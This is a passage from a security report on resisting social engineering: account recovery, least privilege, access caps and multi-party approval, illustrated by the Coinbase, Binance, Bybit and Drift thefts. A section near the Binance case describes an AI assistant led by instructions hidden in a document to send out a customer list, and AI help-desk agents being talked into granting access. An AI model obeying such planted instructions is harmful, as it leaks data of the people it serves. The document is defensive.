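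NIST requires services to notify the account holder whenever a key is added or the account is recovered. Each account must have at least two notification addresses, and the notice goes to all of them except postal ones. A recovery at level 3 also triggers a letter, which is harder to intercept but will arrive too late to stop an attacker who copies files within the hour.

These are minimum rules for organisations that may have millions of users they never meet. An employer knows its staff, chooses their equipment and can ask them to come to an office, so it can be much stricter.

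### The strictest policy

In the strongest arrangement Okta describes, the company registers physical security keys to each account before handing them over. After that, nobody can add or change a sign-in method without using an existing key. The public sign-in page has no "forgot password" link. The last rule in the policy refuses every request that no earlier rule allowed, so an oversight blocks someone instead of letting an attacker in.

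To test this, suppose again that the administrator believes everything the caller says. She opens the registration page and signs in with her key. If the page lets her add a phone app, she can send him a picture of the set-up code, and if it offers a binding code, she can read it to him. The page must therefore accept only a security key plugged into her own computer. Even then, some remote-control software can make a key plugged into the caller's computer appear to be plugged into hers, which is another reason to block outside remote-control tools.

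The company can go further for its forty administrators and twelve help-desk agents by turning off self-registration, which leaves the caller with nothing to ask them for. They don't need the registration page because they each receive two working keys.

Somebody still has to register the keys. The company has moved that decision to the few people who issue them, and they should not take requests by phone. They can work from the personnel system instead, and staff can collect keys in person and show identification. If the company posts a key to someone who works far away, anyone who can change a home address in its records can affect where the key goes. It is safer to send the key and its PIN separately, and to hold any delivery for a week after a change of address.

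Few companies can adopt all of this at once, because most of their staff do not yet have two keys. Okta suggests an ordered set of rules that people move up as they receive keys. The example company's rules might look like this.

| Order | Who it covers | When they can add or change a sign-in method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People with two keys | After signing in again with a key, on a company computer |
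| 2 | People with fewer than two keys | After an identity check, or from the office network during their first few days |
| 3 | Everyone else | Never |

People who rely on rule 2 are the next to receive keys. The rule needs an end date, because an attacker will look for the people it covers. Okta notes that limiting resets to trusted networks stops opportunists but not a determined attacker.

Microsoft recommends similar conditions for its own product. It also recommends requiring a new sign-in every time someone opens the registration page, so that a thief with a stolen session cannot add a key, and blocking registration when the system rates a sign-in as high-risk. Whenever the help desk performs a reset, Microsoft advises sending an alert.

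Okta prefers temporary access codes for people who have passed an identity check. A caller can still persuade an employee to read the code aloud before it expires. The company can reduce this risk by making the code work only on a company computer, or by having the person who issued it watch her use it.

### Why the second key must be somewhere else

The strict policy depends on people rarely losing all their keys. Assuming each key has a 4% chance of being lost each year and each of the 4,000 employees has one key, about 160 employees a year would need recovery, or roughly 13 for each help-desk agent. A company should replace the 4% with the rate from its own records.

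With two keys each, the company loses twice as many keys, about 320 a year. But the employee can almost always use the remaining key to register its replacement, so nobody has to judge who she is. She needs recovery only if she loses the second key before the first replacement arrives. If there are *N* employees, each key has a yearly loss rate *r*, and a replacement takes a fraction *w* of a year, the expected number of double losses is

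*N* × 2*r* × *rw*

The first part, *N* × 2*r*, is the number of first losses, and *rw* is the chance of losing the other key while waiting. With a one-week wait, this gives 4,000 × 0.08 × 0.04/52, or about 0.25 double losses a year, which is about one every four years.

This assumes that the losses are independent, and they often are not. An employee can lose both keys at once in a stolen bag or a house fire. If only 0.5% of staff lose both keys together each year, that adds 20 recoveries, about 80 times as many as independent losses cause. Faster delivery would hardly help. Even if replacements took four weeks instead of one, independent double losses would rise to only about one a year, and they would reach 20 only if replacements took about a year and a half.

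Okta advises people to enrol both a laptop and a phone, which costs nothing extra. This protects well against a broken screen or a dead battery, but many people carry both devices in the same bag. It is better to add a security key that stays in a drawer at home or a locked cabinet at work. If storing keys apart cut the share of staff who lose all their keys at once from 0.5% to 0.05%, the company would have about two such cases a year.

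Having fewer genuine recoveries also makes false ones easier to recognise. Suppose attackers make ten false requests a year.

| Genuine recoveries a year | Share of all requests that are false |
|---|---|
| 160 | 6% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 2 | 83% |

In the first row, an agent who simply believes every caller will be right 94% of the time, and will probably come to regard the checks as a formality. In the last row, a caller who claims to have lost both keys is probably lying, and the company has time to spend half a day on each request. Even at the higher rate of joint loss, the 52 people with the most power would need only about one recovery every four years.

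The arrangement does inconvenience travellers. An employee who loses a key at an airport may be two days away from her other key, and will ask for an exception, just as an attacker would. The company should decide beforehand what she can do without a key. It may be best for an administrator to wait until she gets home, as long as a colleague can cover her work.

### Checking someone who has no key left

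A few people will still lose every way of signing in, and the company has to decide how they can prove who they are. A common method is a remote document check, in which the person photographs a passport or driving licence and then shows their face to the camera. Software compares the face with the photo on the document and checks whether a live person is in front of the camera. Okta recommends this check for rare cases that its strictest policy does not cover.

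A caller's distress might sway a help-desk agent, but it has no effect on the software that runs the check. However, an attacker can hold a picture or a mask up to the camera, or bypass the camera and feed a synthetic video directly into the program. AI has made convincing video much easier to produce. The check therefore depends on detecting forgeries, and the attacker assumed here may be good at forgery as well as persuasion.

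NIST's requirements for sign-in by face give a rough idea of what to expect. Temoshok and colleagues require these systems to detect spoofs shown to the camera, and recommend testing to confirm that fewer than 7% of spoofs are accepted. At a rate of 7%, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 52% chance of getting in, so limits on retries are essential. The 7% covers only what the camera sees. To detect injected video, the system needs evidence that the picture comes from a real camera, such as a signed statement from the device. The company can get that more easily from a laptop it manages than from a stranger's phone.

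An attacker can also defeat the check without forging anything. The attacker starts a recovery, receives a link to the document check and sends it to the employee with a story about updating staff records. She shows her own passport and face, and the check correctly confirms her identity. If the system then gives the new key to whoever started the recovery, the attacker gets it. To prevent this, the company has to tie the check to the device or place where the new key will go. A buyer could ask a supplier to demonstrate what happens when one person starts the process and another completes it.

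Voice is weaker evidence of identity than a face. NIST bans voice recognition at sign-in, and a company should ban it for recovery too. A help-desk agent who thinks "that sounds like him" is also comparing voices, but informally and with no measured error rate.

The employee's manager could also vouch for her. An attacker would then target the manager, who may be easier to persuade than a trained agent and may want the employee back at work quickly. But a manager knows things about the employee that are hard to research, and may be able to walk over to her desk. The manager should speak to the employee on a number or in a place the manager chose, then sign in with a key to record the approval. An agent should never accept a manager's name, or a manager's voice on the same call, as evidence.

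A visit in person is the strongest of these checks against an AI attacker. Even an attacker who can hold a thousand conversations at once has to recruit an accomplice, give them a forged document and send them to a building with cameras. IDPro, an association of identity professionals, notes that physical checks are much harder to attack on a large scale than purely online ones, though some fraud still occurs. With two to twenty recoveries a year, the example company can reasonably ask people to come to the nearest office, where someone compares them with the photograph taken when they joined. With the 160 recoveries a year under the one-key arrangement, the company would be under much more pressure to allow a remote shortcut.

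Some companies may want an AI agent to handle recovery because it costs less than twelve people and would probably follow a written procedure more consistently than the agents in Clorox's complaint allegedly did. But it could also be persuaded, and an attacker could try thousands of variations on a story without a coworker overhearing. Twelve people differ in experience and mood, so a story that works on one may fail on another. If every caller reaches a copy of the same model, a story that works once is likely to keep working until somebody notices. NIST allows recovery through a support agent only after a documented risk analysis, and for an AI agent that analysis should assume that an attacker will eventually find a story that works.

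An AI agent can still do much of the work safely. It can take the report of a loss, suspend the key at once, explain what to bring and book an appointment at the nearest office. The company should not give it permission to register a key, issue a temporary code or change a delivery address. Then even a caller who convinces it completely can get no more than a suspended key and an appointment. The same limits would suit the twelve human agents.

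## Limiting what one person can give away

A help-desk agent who can only suspend a key and book an appointment can give little away, however convincing the caller is. This is an example of least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. Least privilege limits what an attacker gains by persuading, bribing or threatening someone, though it doesn't make anyone harder to persuade.

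### Smaller and shorter permissions

Suppose each of the example company's forty administrators has a single account for email, web browsing and changing other people's access. A program that takes over that account can do all three. The usual remedy is to move administrative work to a second account that functions only on a separate computer without email, web browsing or remote-control software. If the man with the story about the mail migration then persuades an administrator to run a program on her everyday laptop, he gets her email but cannot change anyone's access.

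If she does whatever he asks, he can still have her sit down at the other computer and dictate the changes to her by phone. The second computer makes this harder, because he can't see the screen or click on anything, and he has to know the company's systems well enough to instruct her. He also loses his access when she hangs up, unless one of the changes was to create an account for him.

Most administrators use their powers for only a few hours a week. With temporary access, an administrator requests a particular role when she needs it, and the system withdraws it an hour or two later. Forty permanent administrator accounts give an attacker 40 × 168, or 6,720, account-hours a week to exploit. If each administrator needs her powers for three hours a week, temporary access reduces this to 120 account-hours, less than 2% of the original total. A thief who copies a session at a random moment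 will usually get an account with no special powers.

A caller does not depend on that luck, because he can ask her to request the role while he waits. It helps to grant a role only for a job already in the work queue, and only on the system that the job concerns. His story then has to match a real job that somebody else created.

A company can also divide duties, so that nobody can complete a harmful task alone. For example, it could bar the clerk who enters a supplier's bank details from paying that supplier. But if a caller convinces the clerk that the supplier has changed banks, a colleague may in good faith pay the next invoice to the false account. Dividing duties works only if the colleague checks the details independently. Requiring several people to approve the same action has a similar weakness.

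The system that performs an action should enforce the limits on it. A written rule is weak protection because the attacker may have convinced the person who is supposed to follow it. In Clorox's version of events, the help-desk agents had a procedure and ignored it, and the reset system evidently let them. A limit in the program that staff use is also weak if another program can query the database directly. And if the person on the phone can raise the limit, an attacker will ask them to raise it first.

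### What a cap on customer records costs

Suppose the example company has four million customers and 300 customer-support agents, each of whom can open any record. An attacker who gains one agent's access can copy all four million. If the database limits each agent to 50 records a day, an attacker who goes unnoticed for 14 days, the median in Mandiant's latest figures, gets at most 700. An attacker who controls *a* agents for *d* days under a daily cap of *c* records per agent gets at most *a* × *c* × *d* records. Controlling all 300 agents for two weeks would yield at most 210,000 records, or about 5% of the total.

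The cap will also refuse some legitimate requests, and how many depends on how agents normally work. Suppose each agent opens an average of 35 records a day, and the daily numbers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The 300 agents then make about 10,500 requests a day.

| Daily cap per agent | Records one agent can expose in 14 days | Agents who need more on a typical day | Legitimate requests refused |
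|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 560 | 93 | 590 a day |
| 50 | 700 | 20 | 88 a day |
| 60 | 840 | 2 | 6 a day |
| 70 | 980 | Fewer than 1 | About 1 a week |

A cap of 50 blocks less than 1% of requests, but every day 20 agents have to turn customers away or ask for a higher limit. Raising the cap to 60 prevents 93% of these refusals and exposes another 140 records. The extra 140 hardly matter compared with the four million that could be exposed without a cap, so a company should probably err on the high side. A cap that is too low also leads to frequent requests for exceptions, and an attacker's request would look like all the others.

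Real workloads have more very busy days than a bell curve predicts. After a billing error, every support agent may reach the cap on record lookups before lunch. The system could raise everyone's cap when more customers call, but an attacker with enough AI callers could trigger that increase too. It may be better to let agents open a customer's record only while that customer has an open case, ideally one the customer started after signing in. This rarely interferes with honest work, and it keeps a persuaded agent from browsing other customers' records.

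The cap has to count every record shown in search results, exports and reports. Otherwise an agent could read out a hundred names and phone numbers from a list of results without opening a single record. Blocking downloads can't replace the cap, because anyone can photograph a screen.

Caps on value also limit what an attacker can take. If an agent can refund up to £100 per customer and £1,000 a day in total, an attacker who controls the agent for 14 days can take at most £14,000. The daily cap is necessary because an attacker can split a large refund into small ones.

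### The bribed agents at Coinbase

In May 2025 Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, announced that criminals had bribed some of its overseas support agents to copy customer data. The agents could see names, addresses, phone numbers, email addresses, account balances and transaction histories. They could also see images of passports and driving licences, the last four digits of Social Security numbers and partly hidden bank account numbers. They had no access to passwords or sign-in codes and could not move customers' money.

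Coinbase told Maine's attorney general that the breach affected 69,461 people, which was less than 1% of its monthly customers. The criminals demanded $20 million to keep quiet. Coinbase refused and instead offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to their arrest. It estimated that the incident would cost it $180 million to $400 million.

Coinbase's access rules limited the loss, since the agents could not send the criminals any money. But the criminals wanted the data so that they could contact customers while posing as Coinbase, and a caller who knows someone's balance and recent transactions is much more convincing. When a company decides what its agents may see, it should consider how useful each detail would be to an impersonator, as well as whether a thief could sell it.

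A daily cap alone might not have helped much. Coinbase said the breach began on 26 December 2024 and was discovered on 11 May 2025, 136 days later. At 50 records a day, one agent could have copied 6,800 records, and about ten could have copied all 69,461. In the months before the demand, Coinbase had caught agents through its monitoring looking at records without a business reason, and had fired them. It recognised these cases as a single campaign only after the criminals wrote to it, so when one agent is caught, it is worth checking whether others have been looking at records in the same way.

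Coinbase promised to repay customers whom the criminals had tricked into sending money. It added identity checks for large withdrawals from the affected accounts, spent more on detecting dishonest insiders and announced a new support centre in the United States. Moving support work there may make agents harder to bribe, but only reducing what each agent can see limits how much information a bribed agent can disclose.

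### How attackers reached Binance's wallets

Some companies automate routine approvals, so a caller has nobody to persuade. Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, pays customers' withdrawals from "hot" wallets, which are connected to the internet and send money without a person approving each payment. Donnelly (2026) notes in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* that one of these wallets has processed more than 31 million transactions, far too many for people to check.

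On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.34 billion from Binance's hot wallets. Donnelly calls it the largest theft of any kind on record. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it. Muncaster (2026) quotes at length from Binance's 3 November account of the theft in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*.

The attack began in June, when an engineer on Binance's wallet team clicked a search ad and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs. He had been trying to set up an AI coding assistant, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026). Binance noticed the infection, replaced his computer and changed his credentials. But by then the attackers had learned what he and his colleagues did.

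In September, someone posing as a project director used a genuine recruitment platform to contact another engineer, who was looking for a new job. A fake HR representative shared a social media account with personal photos and videos to win his trust. Binance described this approach as "more advanced and deceptive" than earlier ones (Landymore, 2026, *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*).

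The engineer then had a second interview, with the supposed chief executive of the fake company. Landymore reports that it was by text, but Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, describes a video call. Near the end, the interviewer told him to download a coding test. He downloaded it on his work computer, and it installed malware that his security software didn't detect. Binance had already stopped 57 suspected North Korean attacks that year.

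On 20 October, the attackers used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of two wallet engineers, including the one they had first reached in June. On that engineer's new computer, they found a token that let its holder deploy containers, which are packages of software that run on a company's servers. Nine days later, they logged on to the other wallet engineer's computer, used the token to deploy their own container and ran a script that reached Binance's signing service, the software that signs payments for the wallets.

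### Fifty signatures and four hours

The attackers wrote the transactions they wanted, and Binance's own systems signed them without the attackers ever stealing the wallets' private keys. Between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, five wallets sent the attackers 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP. Transfers of other currencies, including bitcoin, followed.

Binance's largest Ethereum wallet held more than $2.5 billion in 64 assets. Donnelly explains that emptying it with ordinary payments would have taken 64 signatures, each of which might have attracted attention. The attackers instead used EIP-7702, an Ethereum feature introduced in May 2025. It lets a wallet sign a note that tells the network to follow a particular program's instructions from then on.

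Such a note is valid only if it contains the number of the wallet's next transaction. That number kept changing because Binance was constantly paying customers. So the attackers got the signing service to sign fifty notes with consecutive numbers and submitted them all at 20:20. The network accepted one and ignored the other 49. Three minutes and 24 seconds later, a single transaction took about $2.53 billion and left the wallet with exactly one unit of Ethereum's currency. The wallet also controlled a second account, from which the attackers moved another $823 million.

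Binance suspended withdrawals after an internal alert about large transfers, but AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that this did not stop the theft. The largest wallet was by then running the attackers' program, so its transfers no longer passed through Binance's withdrawal system.

Only a new note, signed with the wallet's own key, could cancel the old one. Radar Digital reports that Binance's distributed signing system had no single key that could do this immediately, so Binance had to develop a new procedure during the attack. The last unauthorised transfer went through at 23:56, nearly four hours after the first, and Binance finished revoking the permission on one of the wallets at 00:10.

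About $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total, was frozen or intercepted, though Binance has not necessarily recovered it. Donnelly calculated the day after the theft that the attackers held $3.33 billion in assets that nobody can freeze. Binance has promised to cover its customers' losses. Its findings are preliminary. Bulusu (2026) reports in *Binance taps Google's Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* that Mandiant and two other security companies are reviewing Binance's security.

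### Where the target moved

Automatic payment left no clerk for an attacker to persuade, but it shifted the target to the engineers who could change the payment software and to the tools on their computers. The attack only required the engineer who took the coding test to run a program, whether or not he had authority over payments.

AsiaOne's source said that only a limited number of Binance's engineers had direct access to the wallets. Restricting access this way is sensible, but it also leaves a short list of people to pursue for an attacker who learns who they are. Engineers' computers are hard to protect because engineers constantly install and run new code. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Muncaster that developers' laptops are among the hardest devices to lock down without getting in the way of work. It is therefore safer to assume that an attacker will take over one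 of these computers, and to limit what the attacker can reach from it.

Binance changed the first engineer's credentials in June, but in October his computer again held a token that could put software on the company's servers. If that token had expired after an hour, a copy taken on 20 October would have been useless by the 29th. The attackers could still have waited on his computer for a new token, so a short lifetime would have made this attack harder but not prevented it. Restricting the token to his own computer would have had a similar effect, since the attackers used it from a colleague's.

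The signing service was the last place to limit the loss. If it had refused to send more than $100 million an hour to addresses it had never paid before, ordinary payments to the attackers could have reached at most $400 million over four hours. With this limit, some large customers would have to wait when they withdrew money to a new address.

However, a cap on payments would not have stopped the note that gave away the largest wallet, because it was not a payment and contained no amount. To prevent that, the service would have had to accept only a short list of message types. Designers should therefore limit what a signature allows someone to do, not just the sum written in the request.

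A thief can take no more from a hot wallet than it holds. An exchange that keeps only a few hours' worth of withdrawals there will sometimes have to make customers wait while it adds more. With billions at stake, that delay seems reasonable.

### How access grows back

Even if a company sets good limits, its staff will gradually acquire more access than they need. An administrator who received permanent access for a weekend migration in March may still have it in November. People also keep their old permissions when they change roles, because they rarely report having too many.

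Shared accounts weaken caps because the limit has to cover everyone who uses the account. If six agents share one account, a limit of 50 records a day stops them working by mid-morning, so somebody raises it to 300. A caller who deceives any one of the six can then get 300 records a day, and nobody can tell from the logs which agent opened them.

AI tools are a newer source of excess access. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that Binance's own AI tool was the only new element in the attack. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that the tool had more access than it needed.

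Many AI assistants act with all the permissions of the person using them. They can do nothing that their user could not, but they work much faster, and human slowness has been an unofficial cap on how much data one person can access. A support agent who reads 35 records a day might need three centuries to get through four million, while an AI assistant with the same permissions could copy them in hours.

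An attacker can also deceive the assistant without deceiving its user, by hiding instructions in a document the assistant will read. In *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, a Korean column on the Binance theft, the lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026) gives the example of an assistant that is summarising a client's document and finds an order in it to send out the customer list. Lee recommends separating permission to view from permission to change, and permission to draft from permission to send. He also warns against connecting a whole administrator account to an AI tool for convenience.

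Lee argues that the system itself should restrict what the assistant can read and where it can send that information, because instructing the assistant to ignore outside orders is not enough. At the example company, an assistant that summarises support cases could have its own account that can read only the open case. Even if the assistant followed every instruction from an attacker, it could reveal only that case.

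An access review compares the permissions each account has with the ones it needs. Companies often do this by sending managers a list and asking them to confirm it, but a manager with 200 lines to check by Friday will probably confirm them all. It works better to take the list from the systems, add the date someone last used each permission, and remove the unused ones unless their owner gives a reason to keep them. A first review at the example company might find the following.

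| Finding | Likely explanation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A permission that nobody has used for 90 days | An old job or a finished project | Remove it, unless it is for emergencies |
| One account in use on six computers | A shared account | Give each person an account with its own cap |
| An exception with no end date | A temporary need that somebody forgot | Set an end date, after which the system withdraws it |
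| An AI tool with the same permissions as its user | Whoever installed it connected the user's account | Give it a separate account with fewer permissions |
| A token that works on any computer and never expires | An automated job that somebody set up in a hurry | Replace it with a short-lived token for one computer |

A list of permissions can still miss indirect access. A reviewer looking for people who could approve withdrawals at Binance would have found nobody, because software approved them. The reviewer also has to work backwards from the most harmful actions, as in the company's list of routes, but trace access through programs and computers as well as people. At Binance, the reviewer would have gone from the signing service to the deployment token, then to an engineer's laptop and the AI tool that could reach it. At the example company, the reviewer might start with the customer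 database and find that any of the company's engineers can switch off the cap of 50 records a day.

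## Requiring approval from several people

If any engineer at the example company can switch off the cap of 50 customer records a day, an attacker has to persuade only one engineer. The company could use multi-party authorization, which requires a set number of people to approve an action before it goes ahead. The cryptocurrency exchanges Bybit and Drift both had such a rule when thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit and $285 million from Drift, so how well the rule protects a company depends heavily on the details of its design.

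### From request to execution

Suppose the company requires two approvals to lift the cap, and an engineer wants to lift it for a day while she moves the database to a new supplier. The process has six steps.

1. She files a request that states the exact change, when it should start and when it should end. The system gives the request a number.
2. The system shows each approver what the change would do. The cap would go from 50 records to none for all 300 support agents, which would open four million records. The system works this out from the command it would run, and shows the engineer's own explanation separately.
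3. Each approver who agrees signs the request with a private key.
4. The system counts the valid signatures. They must come from two different people on the list of approvers, and neither can be the engineer herself.
5. The system waits for a fixed period, known as a time lock. It alerts everyone on the list, and any of them can cancel the change.
6. The system checks again for cancellations, makes the change once and records who approved it.

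The signature in step 3 has to cover the whole request. Each approver signs *H*(*m*), where *m* is the full text of the request, including the command, the request number and an expiry time, and *H* is a hash function like the one used at sign-in. An attacker who obtains signatures for lifting the cap for a day cannot use them to lift it for a year, because they would not match the altered request. Some approval tools record only who clicked "approve" on which ticket. If someone can edit the ticket afterwards, the approvals carry over to the new version.

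The approvers can sign with their security keys, because the company's software can put *H*(*m*) in place of the random challenge. But a typical security key has no screen, so each approver still depends on a computer to show her what she is signing.

When an action requires approval from two people, an attacker who persuades only one of them cannot get it approved, and persuading both is harder. The requirement also prevents a single bribed approver from authorizing the action alone.

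### Where to enforce the rule

The database has to check the signatures. If only the administrators' web page checks them, an engineer who can connect to the database directly can skip the check. The company also has to look for ways one person could defeat the rule without breaking it.

| What one person might do | What prevents it |
|---|---|
| Lower the number of approvals from two to one | Changing the rule takes at least as many approvals as the action it protects |
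| Add an account she controls to the list of approvers | Changing the list takes the same approvals |
| Reset an approver's sign-in and approve as him | No single administrator can add a key to an approver's account |
| Install a version of the software that skips the check | The servers run only code that a second engineer has reviewed |
| Copy the data to a server that has no check | Exports and backups need the same approvals |

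The third row is easy to miss in a company with forty administrators. If any of them can register a new key for an approver, an attacker who persuades one administrator can supply both approvals.

Anyone with full control of the machine that checks the signatures can probably get past the check eventually. For the few actions that could do the most harm, the company can split a signing key into five shares, any three of which can together produce a signature. One person with one machine then can't produce a signature by tampering with that machine. But if three people lose their shares, nobody can sign. The company may want an emergency ("break-glass") account for such cases, but opening it should also take two people, because otherwise an attacker will ask one person to open it.

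### What another approver adds

Suppose that *n* people are eligible to approve a request, that *k* of them have to agree, and that the attacker has a chance *p* of deceiving each one. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that the attacker gets enough approvals is

*P*₀ = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from *j* = *k* to *n*

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people out of *n*. With two named approvers and a 5% chance for each, this is just 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%.

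The mistakes may not be independent. Engineers speak of a common-cause failure when one event defeats several safeguards at once, as when a flood stops both a pump and its backup. Here it means a single deception that fools every approver. If that has a chance *c*, the total becomes

*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*P*₀

The table uses *p* = 5% and *c* = 2%. Its last column shows the probability that enough approvers are reachable if each is available 90% of the time.

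| Who has to approve | Independent mistakes only | With a 2% chance of one shared deception | Enough approvers reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two named people | 0.25% | 2.2% | 81% |
| Any two of five | 2.3% | 4.2% | Over 99.9% |
| Any three of five | 0.12% | 2.1% | 99% |
| Any two of 40 | 60% | 61% | Over 99.9% |

If a company lets any two of its forty administrators approve a request, it gains little protection, because an attacker who tries all forty will probably find two who agree. Requiring approval from two named people is much safer, but the company would be unable to get requests approved a fifth of the time. Requiring any three of five named people is a good compromise.

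Once a shared deception is possible, however, further approvers reduce the risk only slightly, because the total cannot fall below *c*. Adding a third named approver to the original two reduces the risk from 2.2% to 2.0%, while halving the chance of a shared deception reduces it to 1.2%.

The formula assumes that the attacker approaches every eligible person once and that all are equally easy to deceive. It also treats *c* as fixed, although a story that convinces five people is probably harder to invent than one that convinces two. Both the 2% and the 5% are illustrative. At Bybit, *c* was close to 100% once the attackers controlled what the signers saw.

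### The false display at Bybit

On 21 February 2025, staff at Bybit began a routine transfer from a "cold" wallet, one whose keys stay offline, to a wallet for everyday payments. Three people had to sign. They used a web page run by another company, Safe, and the page showed them the transfer they expected.

The attack had begun earlier that month with a developer at Safe, who did not work for Bybit. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the developer fell for a social engineering attack. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) quotes Safe's finding that the attackers took over the developer's laptop and used stolen session tokens to bypass the second authentication factor. They then added their own code to Safe's web page.

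Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct what that code did. When one of Bybit's signers was about to sign, the code saved a copy of the real transfer, swapped in a different instruction and sent that to the signer's hardware wallet, a small device that holds the signing key. When the signature came back, the code restored the original transfer on the page. The page worked as usual for other customers.

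The instruction they signed replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one the attackers had written, but moved no money itself. The attackers then needed no more signatures to take 401,347 units of Ethereum's currency, among other assets. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* puts the loss at $1.46 billion.

The signers' hardware wallets received the false instruction and could display at least part of it, which gave the signers one chance to notice it. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, who signed last, said the web address was genuine and the details on the page looked correct, but that he had not checked the transaction on his hardware wallet before signing.

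He might have missed it anyway. Rivas and colleagues show that the real and false versions both appear as long strings of characters. The most important difference was one field, changed from 0 to 1, which let the wallet run another program's code as its own. Even someone who knew what the field meant could have been misled, since Bybit had legitimately used the same setting that January.

Software could have detected the fraud more easily. Rivas and colleagues infer that Safe's server stored the original transfer with a signature for the substitute. Checking the signature against the stored transfer would have exposed the fraud at the first signature, and Safe appears to have since added such a check. Bybit also had an AI system that looked for suspicious withdrawals. Oded Vanunu of the security company Check Point told *Communications of the ACM* that such systems struggle with deception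 that occurs before a transaction reaches the blockchain.

Bybit's attackers did not have to persuade its signers of anything. A persuasive attacker who faces three approvers may have more success deceiving one person who controls what all three see. A company therefore has to include the suppliers of its approval tools when it lists the routes an attacker could take.

### The approvals that did not expire at Drift

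Drift is an exchange on the Solana blockchain. Its Security Council had five members, and any two of them could approve a change of administrator.

In autumn 2025, people posing as a trading firm began meeting Drift's staff at conferences. *Inside the Drift Exploit* (Choudhury, 2026) describes a six-month relationship in which they discussed strategy, asked informed questions and met the same staff again in person. Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* adds that they helped fix minor problems. They also deposited more than $1 million of their own money with Drift, which few people would expect a swindler to do.

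On Solana, a signed transaction normally expires after about 90 seconds. An option called a durable nonce removes the time limit, so someone can sign offline and send the transaction later. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) reconstructs how the attackers used this option.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 March | Four durable-nonce accounts appear on the blockchain. Two are tied to council members and two belong to the attackers, who apparently have two approvals already. |
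| 27 March | Drift replaces its council because a member is changing. This cancels the approvals. |
| 30 March | Another such account appears, tied to a member of the new council. The attackers apparently have two approvals again. |
| 1 April, about 16:05 UTC | A minute after Drift makes a test withdrawal, the attackers submit the approvals and become the exchange's administrator. |

The change of council set the attackers back a week's work but also helped them. Choudhury writes that the old council's actions had been delayed, typically by 24 to 72 hours, and that the new arrangement removed the delay. BlockSec suggests that the reorganisation also made signatures easier to get, since members expect administrative requests during one. Attackers exploited the introduction of passkeys in the same way.

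How the attackers obtained the approvals is still unclear. The Hacker News' *Drift Loses $285 Million* (2026) quotes Drift as calling the approvals "unauthorized or misrepresented". The attackers may have used a false display like the one at Bybit. Choudhury describes two ways they could have got onto Drift contributors' computers.

One contributor opened a folder of code from the supposed trading firm, and it ran a hidden program. Another installed a test version of a wallet app that the firm presented as its own product. The council members may have misunderstood what they were signing, or malware may have altered what they saw. SecurityWeek reports that one member's signature followed another's within a second, which fits approvals collected in advance better than two people reading a request.

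As administrators, the attackers needed one more transaction to disable Drift's defences. The research firm Four Pillars found that the transaction listed the attackers' own nearly worthless token as collateral, let them set its price, and raised the withdrawal limits to around 500 trillion. They then borrowed real assets against the token and emptied the main vaults in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes.

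Early estimates put the loss at $280 million (Garcia, 2026, *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million*) and then $285 million. Drift later put it at $295.4 million in its *Recovery Plan for Affected Users* (2026). In June, Drift (2026) announced that Mandiant had attributed the attack to UNC6862, a North Korean group.

### Designing against a shared deception

Approvers need a display that does not depend on the tool that carries the request. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* recommends decoding each transaction on a separate, secure computer and comparing the result with the hardware wallet byte by byte. That would probably have exposed the substitution at Bybit, but few people will compare long strings carefully every day. Limiting the system to actions it can describe in plain words is better. Rivas and colleagues argue that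 a simpler wallet that could only make transfers would have given Bybit's signers something they could read. At the example company, approvers could read requests on a phone app that gets them directly from the database.

Approvals should also expire. Suppose an attacker sends the same false request to two named approvers once a week for 20 weeks (*t*), and each has an independent 5% chance (*p*) of approving it each time. If approvals last less than a week, both people have to make the mistake in the same week. The chance that this happens at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*²)ᵗ, or 4.9%. If approvals never expire, the attacker can keep one person's approval until the other makes the mistake, and the chance is (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵗ)², or 41%. If approval from any two of five people is enough, the chance is 37% when approvals last less than a week and 94% when they never expire.

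Drift has stopped using durable nonces. *Solana weighs durable nonce removal after Drift exploit* (Brooks, 2026) reports a proposal to remove them from Solana altogether. The removal would wait until at least May 2027 because exchanges and custodians use durable nonces for offline signing.

A time lock delays an approved request so that any one person who sees through it can cancel it. The attacker then has to deceive everyone who could cancel the request, not just the two people needed to approve it. If each of five people has an independent 50% chance of noticing a problem, the chance that all five miss it is about 3%. Four Pillars recommends a delay of at least 48 hours for changes to an exchange's core settings.

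The delay helps only if somebody is watching. The suspicious accounts at Drift were visible on a public blockchain for nine days, and Drift took almost two and a half hours to halt trading after the takeover. Alerts should therefore go to people who did not approve the request, and should describe the change in plain words. Any proposal to shorten the delay should wait for the existing delay to pass, so that nobody can quietly remove it during a reorganisation. Removing someone's access should take effect at once, or an attacker could use the delay to keep a stolen account.

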